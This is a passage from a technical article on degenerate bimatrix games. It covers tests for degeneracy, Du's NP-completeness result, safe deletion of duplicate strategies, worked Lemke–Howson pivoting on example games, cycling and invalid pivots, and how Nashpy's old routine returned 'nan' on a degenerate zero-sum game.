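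1. *Look for duplicate rows and columns.* Compare the rows in both matrices, and then the columns. Two rows that are equal in A prove degeneracy unless another strategy strictly dominates them, and the same holds for columns that are equal in B. Equality in both matrices matters for deletion, discussed below.
2. *Look for several maxima against one pure strategy.* Find the highest entry in each column of A and in each row of B. If any of these occurs twice, the game is degenerate.
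3. *Count best responses at a computed equilibrium.* Calculate Ay and Bᵀx, count how many entries equal the maximum, and compare the counts with the supports of y and x. If either count is larger than the corresponding support, the game is degenerate. This check requires a solver that has already returned a correct equilibrium.

Game 3 fails all three. It is a zero-sum game from *Handle Degenerate games*, a manual page for the Python library Nashpy, and the table gives the row player's payoffs.

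| Game 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 3** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Rows 2 and 3 are identical, and both are best responses to column 5. In equilibrium the column player mixes columns 4 and 5 equally, and all three rows give a payoff of −1/2, so the row player has three best responses to a mixed strategy with a support of two columns.

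Other degenerate games pass some of the checks:

| Game | Duplicates? | Several maxima against a pure strategy? | Too many best responses at an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2 | no | yes | on the segment, but not at the isolated equilibrium |
| Game 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock | no | yes | not at the uniform equilibrium |
| Average-row game | no | no | with the equal column mixture, but not at the pure equilibria |

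The average-row game has two pure equilibria, row 1 with column 4 and row 2 with column 5. If the solver returns either of them, the game passes every check even though it is degenerate. The checks miss the degeneracy because they examine only the pure strategies and the returned equilibrium, while the definition covers all mixed strategies.

Comparing the sizes of the two supports at an equilibrium can miss ties that counting best responses detects. In Game 2, row 1 and column 4 form an equilibrium where both supports have size one, but row 1 has two best responses.

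*On testing degeneracy of bi-matrix games* (Campbell and Knight, 2015) gives a complete test for degeneracy, developed for SageMath. For every set of rows and every larger set of columns, the program looks for a row strategy that uses exactly those rows and makes all those columns best responses. It then repeats the search with the players exchanged. The game is degenerate exactly when the program finds such a strategy. An m×n game has (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) pairs of supports, or about a million for a 10×10 game and about a trillion for a 20×20 game.

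Du's main theorem is that it "is NP-complete to decide whether a bimatrix game is degenerate," so deciding whether a game is nondegenerate is co-NP-complete. Anyone given a strategy with too many best responses can quickly confirm that the game is degenerate by counting them. Finding such a strategy is hard, which Du shows by turning a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a game.

The puzzle is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list of n clauses, each with three true-or-false conditions. Each column of the game represents one of the seven ways to satisfy one clause. For each column, the row player has a matching row with a payoff of 1 against that column and 0 against the others. A special row has a payoff of 1/n against every column. Further rows have a payoff slightly above 1/2 against either of two columns that assign opposite values to the same variable.

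If an assignment satisfies all the clauses, the column player can choose the n corresponding columns with probability 1/n each. The n matching rows and the special row then all earn 1/n, so a mixed strategy with a support of n has n + 1 best responses, which makes the game degenerate. If two of the chosen columns contradicted each other, the row for that contradiction would earn more than 1/n and break the tie. Du proves that the game is degenerate only if a satisfying assignment exists, so a fast test for degeneracy would also solve 3-SAT. The journal version, *On the complexity of deciding degeneracy in a bimatrix game* (2013), concerns sparse payoff matrices, in which most entries are zero. Ickstadt and colleagues note that deciding degeneracy is NP-hard even for sparse games.

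### When it is safe to remove duplicates

If two rows are identical in both A and B, deleting one of them is safe. Moving probability from one to the other doesn't change either player's payoff or best replies. An equilibrium of the smaller game remains an equilibrium of the original when the program restores the deleted row with probability zero. Conversely, any equilibrium of the original game becomes one of the smaller game if we add the deleted row's probability to that of the remaining copy. The deletion removes only the choice of how to divide probability between the copies. For Game 3, Nashpy's support enumeration lists two equilibria, which differ only in whether the row player uses row 2 or row 3.

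Rows that are equal in only one matrix need more care:

- If they are equal only in A, every equilibrium of the smaller game is still valid, because the deleted row offers the row player nothing new. But the deletion may lose other equilibria. Suppose the row player always earns 1 and the column player earns 1 for matching the row's number and 0 otherwise. Deleting row 2 then loses the equilibrium in which both players choose 2.
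- If they are equal only in B, the deleted row may earn the row player more than the remaining one, and the solver may return a profile that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

In a zero-sum game, rows that are equal in A are also equal in B. One of two near-duplicate rows can be safely deleted if a small regret is acceptable. If the row player's payoffs from the two rows differ by at most ε in every column, switching to the deleted row gains at most ε. The column player's regret remains zero because the row player's strategy is unchanged.

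The program should delete the row only from the matrix it passes to the solver and keep the strategy itself, since two strategies that tie now may differ against later opponents.

Deleting duplicates does not always make the game nondegenerate. Without row 3, Game 3 still has a tie between rows 1 and 2 against column 6. The column player loses 1 by playing column 6, whichever row the opponent chooses, so column 6 is strictly dominated. Deleting it too leaves a nondegenerate 2×2 game. The average-row game has no duplicates or strictly dominated strategies to delete, so the solver has to handle the tie.

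## Running Lemke–Howson step by step

Running the algorithm first on a game without harmful ties makes it easier to see what a tie disrupts. *Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* (Lemke and Howson, 1964) presented the algorithm as a constructive proof that equilibria exist, meaning that following its steps produces an equilibrium. The steps use only arithmetic and comparisons, so if all payoffs are rational, the equilibrium probabilities are rational too.

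### Moving from corner to corner

The algorithm moves along the edges of the polytopes P and Q, which represent the row and column players' rescaled strategies. It needs positive payoffs, so a program first adds a constant to each matrix. A zero-sum game always needs this step, because whatever one player wins the other loses, so the two matrices cannot both be positive. Without it, P or Q may extend to infinity, and an edge may never reach another corner. (According to von Stengel, Lemke and Howson made all payoffs negative instead and started at the end of an infinite edge. Most programs now use positive payoffs.)

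1. Start at the artificial equilibrium, where x and y are both zero vectors. Here x has labels 1 to m and y has labels m + 1 to m + n.
2. Choose a label k and drop it. If k is a row, move x along the edge of P on which x keeps all its other labels. If k is a column, move y in the same way in Q.
3. The corner at the end of the edge has one new label. If it is k, stop.
4. Otherwise, the other player's vector already has that label, so it now appears twice. Drop it from the other player's vector by moving along an edge of the other polytope, and go back to step 3.

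The moves alternate between P and Q. Every label except k is present throughout, so when k returns, the pair has all its labels, and rescaling each vector to sum to one gives an equilibrium. Savani notes in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* that the only free choice is the first one, which label k to drop.

### From moves to pivots

A program carries out these moves by rewriting equations. The variables that take up the slack are s = 1 − Bᵀx for the columns and r = 1 − Ay for the rows. In Game 1 they are

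s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 2x₁ − 6x₂ − x₃

and

r₁ = 1 − 3y₄ − 3y₅
r₂ = 1 − 2y₄ − 5y₅
r₃ = 1 − 6y₅.

Each group of equations is a *tableau*. The basic variables are on the left, and the variables on the right are all zero, so each basic variable currently equals the constant in its equation. At the start, every s and r equals 1.

The variables form pairs, xᵢ with rᵢ for each row and yⱼ with sⱼ for each column, and both variables in a pair share a label. As before, a point has a label when a variable with that label equals zero. If rᵢ = 0, row i is a best response.

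To drop a label, the program increases the corresponding variable, called the *entering variable*, from zero. As it rises, some basic variables in the same tableau fall, and the first to reach zero is the *leaving variable*. The program finds it with the *minimum ratio test*, which divides each falling variable's current value by its rate of decrease and picks the variable with the smallest ratio. The program then solves the leaving variable's equation for the entering variable and substitutes the result into the tableau's other equations. This operation, called a *pivot*, moves x or y to the next corner.

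The next entering variable is the partner of the one that just left. If s₄ leaves, for example, column 4 has become a best response, so the column player may start to use it and y₄ enters. If x₃ leaves, the row player has stopped using row 3, so row 3 no longer has to be a best response and r₃ enters.

```
given: matrices A and B with positive entries, and a label k
tableaux: s = 1 − Bᵀx and r = 1 − Ay
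entering := x_k if k is a row, y_k if k is a column
repeat:
    for each basic variable that falls as entering rises:
        ratio := its value / the rate at which it falls
    leaving := the variable with the smallest ratio
    solve the equation of leaving for entering
    substitute the result into the rest of that tableau
    if leaving has label k: stop the loop
    entering := the partner of leaving
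return x / sum(x) and y / sum(y)
```

### Game 1 with label 1 dropped

The first entering variable is x₁. The slack s₄ falls at rate 3 and s₅ at rate 2, so the ratios are 1/3 and 1/2, and s₄ leaves. Its partner y₄ enters the other tableau, where r₁ falls at rate 3, r₂ falls at rate 2, and r₃ does not change.

| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves | Labels of x | Labels of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
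| start | | | | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | x₁ | s₄: 1/3, s₅: 1/2 | s₄ | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | y₄ | r₁: 1/3, r₂: 1/2 | r₁ | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |

The variable r₁ has label 1, so the algorithm stops after two pivots with x = (1/3, 0, 0) and y = (1/3, 0). Rescaling gives (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0), the pure equilibrium of row 1 and column 4.

### Game 1 with label 2 dropped

Now x₂ enters. It can rise to 1/2 before s₄ reaches zero, but only to 1/6 before s₅ does, so s₅ leaves. Solving its equation for x₂ and substituting gives

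x₂ = 1/6 − (1/3)x₁ − (1/6)x₃ − (1/6)s₅
s₄ = 2/3 − (7/3)x₁ − (8/3)x₃ + (1/3)s₅.

The partner of s₅ is y₅. In the other tableau the ratios are 1/3 for r₁, 1/5 for r₂ and 1/6 for r₃, so r₃ leaves, and the equations become

y₅ = 1/6 − (1/6)r₃
r₁ = 1/2 − 3y₄ + (1/2)r₃
r₂ = 1/6 − 2y₄ + (5/6)r₃.

Next x₃ enters. The ratio for x₂ is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1 and the ratio for s₄ is (2/3)/(8/3) = 1/4, so s₄ leaves:

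x₃ = 1/4 − (7/8)x₁ − (3/8)s₄ + (1/8)s₅
x₂ = 1/8 − (3/16)x₁ + (1/16)s₄ − (3/16)s₅.

Finally, y₄ enters. It does not affect y₅. The ratio for r₁ is (1/2)/3 = 1/6 and the ratio for r₂ is (1/6)/2 = 1/12, so r₂ leaves. It has label 2, and the algorithm stops.

| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves | Labels of x | Labels of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | x₂ | s₄: 1/2, s₅: 1/6 | s₅ | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 5 |
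| 2 | y₅ | r₁: 1/3, r₂: 1/5, r₃: 1/6 | r₃ | 1, 3, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | x₃ | x₂: 1, s₄: 1/4 | s₄ | 1, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | y₄ | r₁: 1/6, r₂: 1/12 | r₂ | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |

The result is x = (0, 1/8, 1/4) and y = (1/12, 1/6). The entries of x sum to 3/8 and those of y to 1/4. Dividing each vector by its sum gives the equilibrium, (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The row player's payoff is the reciprocal of the sum of y, which is 4, and the column player's is the reciprocal of the sum of x, which is 8/3.

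Many programs avoid fractions with *integer pivoting*, which Nashpy's *The Lemke Howson Algorithm* demonstrates on a 2×2 game. Instead of dividing an equation by a number, the program multiplies the other equations. After the first pivot above, the equations for P would be

14x₁ + 16x₃ + 6s₄ − 2s₅ = 4
2x₁ + 6x₂ + x₃ + s₅ = 1.

The ratios for x₃ are then 4/16 and 1/1. As Oyama notes, a program can compare two such ratios without rounding error by multiplying crosswise, here 4 × 1 against 1 × 16. Oyama's version also divides each updated equation by the previous pivot's coefficient, which never leaves a remainder and keeps the numbers from growing faster than necessary. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a power of ten turns simulated averages such as 95.9 into whole numbers without changing any best response.

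### The dropped label as a subsidy

The path has an economic interpretation, which von Stengel credits to Wilson and van den Elzen. Suppose the row player receives a subsidy for using row k, large enough to make row k the best choice. The column player responds to row k. The subsidy then changes as the algorithm moves, so that both players are always in equilibrium in the subsidised game. The algorithm stops when row k no longer needs a subsidy or when the row player no longer uses it.

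With label 2 dropped in Game 1, the row player starts with row 2, and the column player's best response is column 5. Against column 5, row 2 earns 5 and row 3 earns 6, so a subsidy of 1 for row 2 makes the row player indifferent between them. This is the position after the second pivot. The third pivot moves probability from row 2 to row 3 until the column player is indifferent between the columns, which happens when the row player's mix is (0, 1/3, 2/3). In the fourth pivot, the column player starts to use column 4, with probability q. Row 3 then earns 6 − 6q and row 2 earns 5 − 3q, so the necessary subsidy is 1 − 3q. The path reaches the equilibrium at q = 1/3, where the subsidy is zero.

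When label 1 is dropped, the subsidy disappears almost at once, because column 4 is the best response to row 1 and row 1 is the best response to column 4 without a subsidy.

### Why the algorithm stops at an equilibrium

In a nondegenerate game, every corner of P has exactly m labels and every corner of Q has exactly n. Among the pairs of corners that together have every label except possibly k, two pairs are neighbours if a single move leads from one to the other while keeping all the labels other than k.

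*Every pair has at most two neighbours.* As we saw when counting equilibria, a pair that is missing label k has two neighbours, because exactly one of its labels appears twice. A pair that has k, such as the artificial equilibrium, has only one neighbour.

*The path never returns to a pair.* Suppose it did, and consider the first pair it repeats. The algorithm has already visited all of this pair's neighbours, which are the one it moved to next and, unless the pair is the starting point, the one it came from. To return, it must come from one of these neighbours. Either it has visited that neighbour twice, which contradicts this pair being the first repeat, or it left the pair and came straight back. It cannot come straight back, because after picking up a duplicate label it always drops the other copy.

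*The path ends at an equilibrium.* P and Q have finitely many corners, so a path without repetitions must stop. While k is missing, there is always a next move, because P and Q are bounded and some variable must eventually reach zero. The algorithm therefore stops at a pair with all its labels, other than the artificial equilibrium, to which the path never returns. Both vectors must also be nonzero so that we can rescale them. If y were zero, no row would be a best response, so x would need the labels of all the rows and would also be zero. The pair would then be the artificial equilibrium, which we have ruled out. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that x is nonzero.

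The proof uses nondegeneracy to claim that every pair has at most two neighbours. In the tableau, nondegeneracy means that only one variable has the smallest ratio. If two variables tie, both reach zero but only one leaves the basis. The corner then has an extra label, which can give the pair a third neighbour, so the rest of the proof no longer follows.

### Equilibria the algorithm cannot reach

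Even without ties, the algorithm finds only one equilibrium per run, and trying every label does not necessarily find them all. Game 1 has three equilibria, but its five labels lead to only two of them:

| Dropped label | Pivots | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | row 1 and column 4 |
| 2 | 4 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) |
| 3 | 3 | row 1 and column 4 |
| 4 | 2 | row 1 and column 4 |
| 5 | 4 | (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3) |

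No run from the artificial equilibrium reaches (4/5, 1/5, 0) and (2/3, 1/3). Shapley's signed version of the Lemke–Howson theorem, used in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026), explains why. Each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game has a sign, +1 or −1, which is calculated from a determinant and does not depend on the dropped label. The two ends of a path have opposite signs. The artificial equilibrium has sign −1, so a run that starts there can end only at an equilibrium with sign +1.

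Each path joins a positive end to a negative one, so there are equally many of each. The artificial equilibrium is one of the negative ends, so a nondegenerate game has exactly one more positive equilibrium than negative ones. If the game has three equilibria, one is negative, and dropping a label at the artificial equilibrium never leads to it. In the 10×10 game where both players earn 1 for choosing the same number and 0 otherwise, 511 of the 1,023 equilibria are negative. Most of the positive ones can't be reached from the artificial equilibrium either, because dropping any label there leads in two pivots to one of the ten pure equilibria.

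Restarting the algorithm from an equilibrium it has already found can lead to one it missed. Oyama's program tries every label from the artificial equilibrium and then restarts from the last equilibrium it found. In Game 1, it restarts at the equilibrium (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3), drops label 1, and reaches the missing equilibrium in two more pivots.

But restarting does not always work. Oyama tests a 3×3 game from a 2007 chapter by von Stengel, in which the players have symmetric roles:

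| | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 4, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 5, 5 |

The game has three equilibria: both players use their third strategy (row 3 and column 6), both use the probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 0), or both use (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Starting from the artificial equilibrium, dropping label 1, 2 or 3 leads to row 3 and column 6 after five, three or two pivots respectively. By symmetry, dropping any column label leads there too. Since each path can be followed backwards, dropping any label at row 3 and column 6 leads back to the artificial equilibrium. The two mixed equilibria are connected only to each other, so no sequence of restarts reaches them.

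*Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) proves that runs from the artificial equilibrium can also miss equilibria when the matrix A + B has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. These games are only one step more general than zero-sum games, for which A + B is zero.

An analyst who needs every equilibrium needs a different method, such as the program lrsNash, by Avis and colleagues, which lists all the corners of P and looks for corners of Q with the missing labels. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) concludes that no method can be faster for general bimatrix games, since some games have so many equilibria that listing them takes that long. A loop that needs only one equilibrium per round can work without the unreachable ones, but the choice of label can determine which opponents the next policy trains against.

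### How many pivots a run can take

Counting corners gives a useful limit on the length of the path, which the termination proof does not. Each corner x of P can pair with at most two corners of Q so that the pair has every label except possibly k, so the path visits at most twice as many pairs as P has corners. According to von Stengel, the largest possible number of corners in an n×n game grows roughly like 2.598ⁿ. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (2025) uses this limit for a method that first looks for pure equilibria, then for ones with small supports, and runs Lemke–Howson only if both searches fail.

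Typical games need far fewer pivots. *An experimental analysis of Lemke-Howson algorithm* (2008) found that the average number of pivots on games with uniformly random payoffs grew roughly as the seventh power of the game's size. Doubling the size would multiply the number of pivots by about 128, and the standard algorithm was practical only up to a few hundred strategies per player. Many of these pivots came from bad choices of the first label. A heuristic that avoids those choices made the number of pivots grow only linearly, and games well beyond 1000×1000 became solvable in reasonable time. These are averages for one kind of random game, and the payoffs in an empirical game are usually neither independent nor uniform.

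In some games every first label is bad. Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed nondegenerate d×d games, for even d, with a single equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies. They built P and Q from *dual cyclic polytopes*, which have as many corners as possible for their dimension and number of sides, and arranged the labels so that every path is long. Their formulas for the path lengths, based on Fibonacci numbers, give the following numbers of pivots:

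| Size of game | Best first label | Worst first label |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 8 | 20 |
| 20×20 | 3,192 | 2,178,308 |
| 40×40 | 4,356,616 | about 4 trillion |

Adding one strategy per player multiplies the number of pivots by about 1.43 with the best first label and by about 2.06 with the worst. Lemke–Howson therefore does not run in polynomial time, even with the best first label.

Support enumeration solves these square games easily. It guesses which strategies each player uses and solves the resulting equations, and in these games the guess that both players use all their strategies is correct. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed d×2d games in which the column player uses only half of the columns in equilibrium, and shuffled the columns at random. Support enumeration must then try about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ supports on average, and the Lemke–Howson paths are still exponentially long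 for every first label.

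## What goes wrong when the ratio test ties

Lemke–Howson always finishes on those games, however slowly, because they are nondegenerate. Game 2 is the same as Game 1 except that the column player gets 3 instead of 2 for playing column 5 against row 1. In Game 2, the ratio test can tie at the algorithm's first pivot.

### Two paths through Game 2

The equations for r are the same as in Game 1, and the equations for s are

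s₄ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 3x₁ − 6x₂ − x₃.

Dropping label 1 brings x₁ into the basis. As x₁ increases, s₄ and s₅ both fall from 1 at rate 3, so both ratios are 1/3 and the minimum ratio test does not determine which variable leaves.

Suppose s₄ leaves. The equations become

x₁ = 1/3 − (2/3)x₂ − x₃ − (1/3)s₄
s₅ = 0 − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + s₄.

Next y₄ enters and r₁ leaves, as in Game 1, and the algorithm stops at row 1 and column 4 after two pivots. The variable s₅ is still basic with value zero, but this has no effect because the path ends before another variable enters its tableau.

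If s₅ leaves instead, the equations become

x₁ = 1/3 − 2x₂ − (1/3)x₃ − (1/3)s₅
s₄ = 0 + 4x₂ − 2x₃ + s₅,

and the path is longer:

| Pivot | Enters | Ratios | Leaves | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | s₄: 1/3, s₅: 1/3 | s₅ | (1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | y₅ | r₁: 1/3, r₂: 1/5, r₃: 1/6 | r₃ | (1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 1/6) |
| 3 | x₃ | x₁: 1, s₄: 0 | s₄ | (1/3, 0, 0) | (0, 1/6) |
| 4 | y₄ | r₁: 1/6, r₂: 1/12 | r₂ | (1/3, 0, 0) | (1/12, 1/6) |
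| 5 | x₂ | x₁: 1/8 | x₁ | (0, 1/8, 1/4) | (1/12, 1/6) |

In the third pivot, x₃ cannot rise, because s₄ is already zero and would become negative. x₃ replaces s₄ as a basic variable, but x does not change. The fifth pivot changes x, and rescaling gives the isolated equilibrium, (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3).

Both choices succeed because each follows the path the algorithm would take in a nearby game without the tie. If column 5 earned slightly less than 3 against row 1, s₄ would reach zero first, and if it earned slightly more, s₅ would. The algorithm can therefore still find an equilibrium after a tie, although the tie can change which one it finds.

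### Why the termination proof no longer applies

After a tie, the variable that did not leave stays basic at zero, and a later pivot in the same tableau may have a ratio of zero. In a nondegenerate game, every corner has one tableau, so each pivot leads to a new corner. In Game 2, the corner (1/3, 0, 0) has four tableaux, in which x₁ is basic together with s₄, s₅, x₂ or x₃. A program can pivot among them without leaving the corner.

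The path can also branch. After the first pivot, x has labels 2, 3, 4 and 5, and y has labels 4 and 5. Only label 1 is missing, but labels 4 and 5 both appear twice. The pair has three neighbours: the artificial equilibrium it came from and the two pairs reached by dropping either label 4 or label 5 from y. As von Stengel notes, the path is unique only in a nondegenerate game.

The third neighbour lets a path return to a pair it has already visited, which the termination proof ruled out. There are only finitely many tableaux, and some variable can always leave because P and Q are bounded. So a run that follows valid ratio tests either stops at an equilibrium or returns to an earlier combination of tableaux and entering variable. If the program always breaks the same tie in the same way, it then repeats the same pivots forever, which is called *cycling*.

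### Cycling

The classic examples concern Lemke's algorithm, a more general pivoting method that includes Lemke–Howson as a special case. Chang (1979), in *Least-Index Resolution of Degeneracy in Linear Complementarity Problems*, gives a problem with three matched pairs of variables in which the algorithm returns to an earlier tableau after four pivots, only one of which involves a tie. The variable that must reach zero for a solution takes the values 2, 1, 1 and 3 before returning to 2, so a cycle can include pivots that change the variables' values. Chang's problem has no solution, and breaking the tie the other way would end the run without one.

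Chang's second example, which has four matched pairs and a matrix of positive numbers, does have a solution. But when the program breaks every tie by choosing the variable with the smallest index, the algorithm enters a cycle of four pivots, all with a ratio of zero. The cycle contains one tie, and choosing the other variable there leads to the solution.

This second example can be converted into a bimatrix game on which Lemke–Howson itself cycles. Reverse the signs of Chang's matrix and of his column of constants, put the constants in a new first column, add a first row of zeros, and then add 4 to everything. The result is a 5×5 matrix of payoffs for the row player:

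| | Column 6 | Column 7 | Column 8 | Column 9 | Column 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Row 2** | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 3** | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Row 4** | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Row 5** | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The column player earns 1 for choosing the column in the same position as the row (column 6 for row 1, column 7 for row 2, and so on) and 0 otherwise. The equations for s are therefore s₆ = 1 − x₁, s₇ = 1 − x₂, and so on. No ties can occur in these equations, and each xᵢ is always 0 or 1.

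If the solver drops label 1 and breaks ties by removing the lowest-numbered variable, x₁ enters first and s₆ leaves. Then y₆ enters, and r₂, r₃ and r₄ tie at a ratio of 1/14, so r₂ leaves. Four more pivots lead to x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) and y = (1/18, 1/9, 0, 0, 0). In the last of these, y₁₀ enters and r₄ leaves with a ratio of zero. The next entering variable is x₄, and the following eight pivots repeat without end.

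| Pivot in the cycle | Enters | Leaves | Ratio | x after the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₄ | s₉ | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) |
| 2 | y₉ | r₃ | 0 | unchanged |
| 3 | x₃ | s₈ | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| 4 | y₈ | y₉ | 0 | unchanged |
| 5 | s₉ | x₄ | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) |
| 6 | r₄ | y₈ (tied with y₁₀) | 0 | unchanged |
| 7 | s₈ | x₃ | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 8 | r₃ | r₄ | 0 | unchanged |

While x moves around the four corners of a square, y stays at one corner of Q. That corner has seven labels instead of five, because rows 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all best responses to it and columns 8, 9 and 10 are unplayed. The four pivots that should move y have a ratio of zero, so they only change which variables are basic. The eighth pivot removes r₄ from the basis, so x₄ enters again.

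Every pivot in this cycle satisfies the minimum ratio test, so the program has made no arithmetic mistake. If y₁₀ leaves the basis instead of y₈ in the sixth pivot, the run ends at an equilibrium in which the row player plays rows 1, 4 and 5 with probability 1/3 each and the column player plays columns 6, 9 and 10 with probabilities 5/31, 12/31 and 14/31.

A program that cycles runs forever unless it has a limit on the number of pivots. The game above was built to cause cycling, and a program is unlikely to meet one like it by chance. But rounding can cause cycles too. In *Formulation, degeneracy, and finite precision*, Munson ran Lemke's method on random problems with PATH, a solver for complementarity problems, and detected cycles in which the variables changed value. He traced them to pivot rules that slightly perturb the path, which can make the solver leave the true path. He conjectured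 that similar perturbations from finite-precision arithmetic could make even the standard lexicographic rule cycle.

### Invalid pivots

A program can also fail by choosing a leaving variable that the minimum ratio test does not allow. Some variable then becomes negative, and the point is no longer in P or Q. The algorithm may still stop, because its stopping test checks only the labels.

One way to make this mistake is to ignore ratios of zero. The teaching notes *07 The Lemke Howson algorithm* give the rule as choosing the row with the "minimum positive ratio". This works in a nondegenerate game because every basic variable is positive, so no valid ratio is zero. It fails on the longer path in Game 2, where the ratios at the third pivot are 1 for x₁ and 0 for s₄. A program that skips the zero lets x₁ leave, and the algorithm stops because x₁ has label 1.

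The result is x = (0, 0, 1) and y = (0, 1/6), which rescale to row 3 and column 5. These are valid probabilities, but against row 3 the column player earns 1 from column 5 and would earn 3 from column 4, a regret of 2. The mistake is visible in the tableau, where s₄ is now −2. A program that reads only x and y would miss it and return the profile, and an iterative method would train its next policies against that profile.

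A second mistake is to pivot on an entry of zero. A pivot solves an equation for the entering variable, which is impossible if the equation does not contain that variable. A careful ratio test skips such an equation because its basic variable does not fall as the entering variable rises. But a program that computes all the ratios before choosing the best one may divide zero by zero.

Rounding can turn a zero into a small nonzero number. In standard floating-point arithmetic, for example, 3 × 0.1 − 0.3 is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of zero. If an entry and a constant that should both be zero each contain an error of about this size, their ratio can be almost anything, including the smallest in the tableau. Simulated payoffs are usually decimals, so a program that works on integer examples may choose an invalid pivot on an empirical game.

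### Game 3 by hand

Nashpy uses Game 3 to show that its Lemke–Howson routine can fail. In this zero-sum game, row 1 pays the row player 0, −1 and 1 against columns 4, 5 and 6, and rows 2 and 3 both pay −1, 0 and 1. (Nashpy's *Degenerate games*, an older page with the same example, displays a third row of −1, 1, 0 above the code, but the code itself uses −1, 0, 1.)

In equilibrium, the column player mixes columns 4 and 5 equally. For those columns to be equally good, the row player must choose row 1 with probability 1/2 but can split the remaining probability between rows 2 and 3 in any proportion. The equilibria are therefore (1/2, t, 1/2 − t) against (1/2, 1/2, 0), for any t from 0 to 1/2. The documented output is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the row player and a single "nan" ("not a number") for the column player.

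The game itself is easy for Lemke–Howson. Adding 2 to all payoffs gives

s₄ = 1 − 2x₁ − 3x₂ − 3x₃
s₅ = 1 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃
s₆ = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃

and

r₁ = 1 − 2y₄ − y₅ − 3y₆
r₂ = 1 − y₄ − 2y₅ − 3y₆
r₃ = 1 − y₄ − 2y₅ − 3y₆.

Drop label 1. When x₁ enters, the ratios are 1/2, 1/3 and 1, and s₅ leaves. When y₅ enters, the ratio for r₁ is 1, and r₂ and r₃ tie at 1/2. Suppose r₂ leaves. The second group of equations becomes

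y₅ = 1/2 − (1/2)y₄ − (3/2)y₆ − (1/2)r₂
r₁ = 1/2 − (3/2)y₄ − (3/2)y₆ + (1/2)r₂
r₃ = r₂.

The last equation means only that rows 2 and 3 are identical. Next x₂ enters. The ratios are 1/2 for x₁, 1/5 for s₄ and 2 for s₆, so s₄ leaves. Finally y₄ enters. The ratios are 1 for y₅ and 1/3 for r₁, and r₃ does not change because its equation does not contain y₄. So r₁ leaves, and the algorithm stops after four pivots with x = (1/5, 1/5, 0) and y = (1/3, 1/3, 0). Rescaling each vector to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium in which both players use (1/2, 1/2, 0).

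If r₃ leaves at the tie instead, rows 2 and 3 exchange roles and the result is (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). Either choice works, so the tie alone does not explain the failure.

### How the old code failed

The old Nashpy routine also adds 2 to Game 3's payoffs and uses integer pivoting. It follows the first three pivots above, letting r₂ leave at the tie because that row comes first. The column player's tableau is then

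2r₁ − r₂ + 3y₄ + 3y₆ = 1
r₂ + y₄ + 2y₅ + 3y₆ = 1
−2r₂ + 2r₃ = 0.

The variable y₄ has the coefficients 3, 1 and 0, and the constants are 1, 1 and 0. The main routine gets its pivot row from a helper function in another file. The fault is probably that this function compares all three rows, including the third, where it divides 0 by 0. In NumPy, the numerical library that Nashpy uses, this division gives "nan". When NumPy searches a list for the position of the largest or smallest number, it returns the position of a "nan" if there is one. The program would then pivot on the third row, where the coefficient of y₄ is zero.

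Such a pivot destroys the tableau. The worked examples in *05 Lemke Howson Algorithm* show how Nashpy updates each of the other rows: it multiplies the row by the pivot entry and subtracts a multiple of the pivot row. With a pivot entry of zero, the multiplication erases the original row and leaves only a multiple of the pivot row:

6r₂ − 6r₃ = 0
2r₂ − 2r₃ = 0
−2r₂ + 2r₃ = 0.

All three equations now state that r₂ = r₃, and the column player's strategy has disappeared.

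The routine works out which variables are basic from the tableau instead of keeping a list. A variable apparently counts as basic if its column has exactly one nonzero entry, which is the rule in *Appendix: Integer Pivoting*, a chapter that uses Nashpy. In the destroyed tableau, no column has exactly one nonzero entry, so every variable counts as nonbasic. Nonbasic variables supply the labels, so all six labels appear to be present and the loop stops.

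The routine then reads the probabilities. It records a value for each nonzero entry in the columns for y₄ and y₅, but both columns contain only zeros, so it records nothing for them. It records 0 for y₆. The column player's vector therefore has a single entry, 0, and dividing it by its sum, also 0, gives a single "nan".

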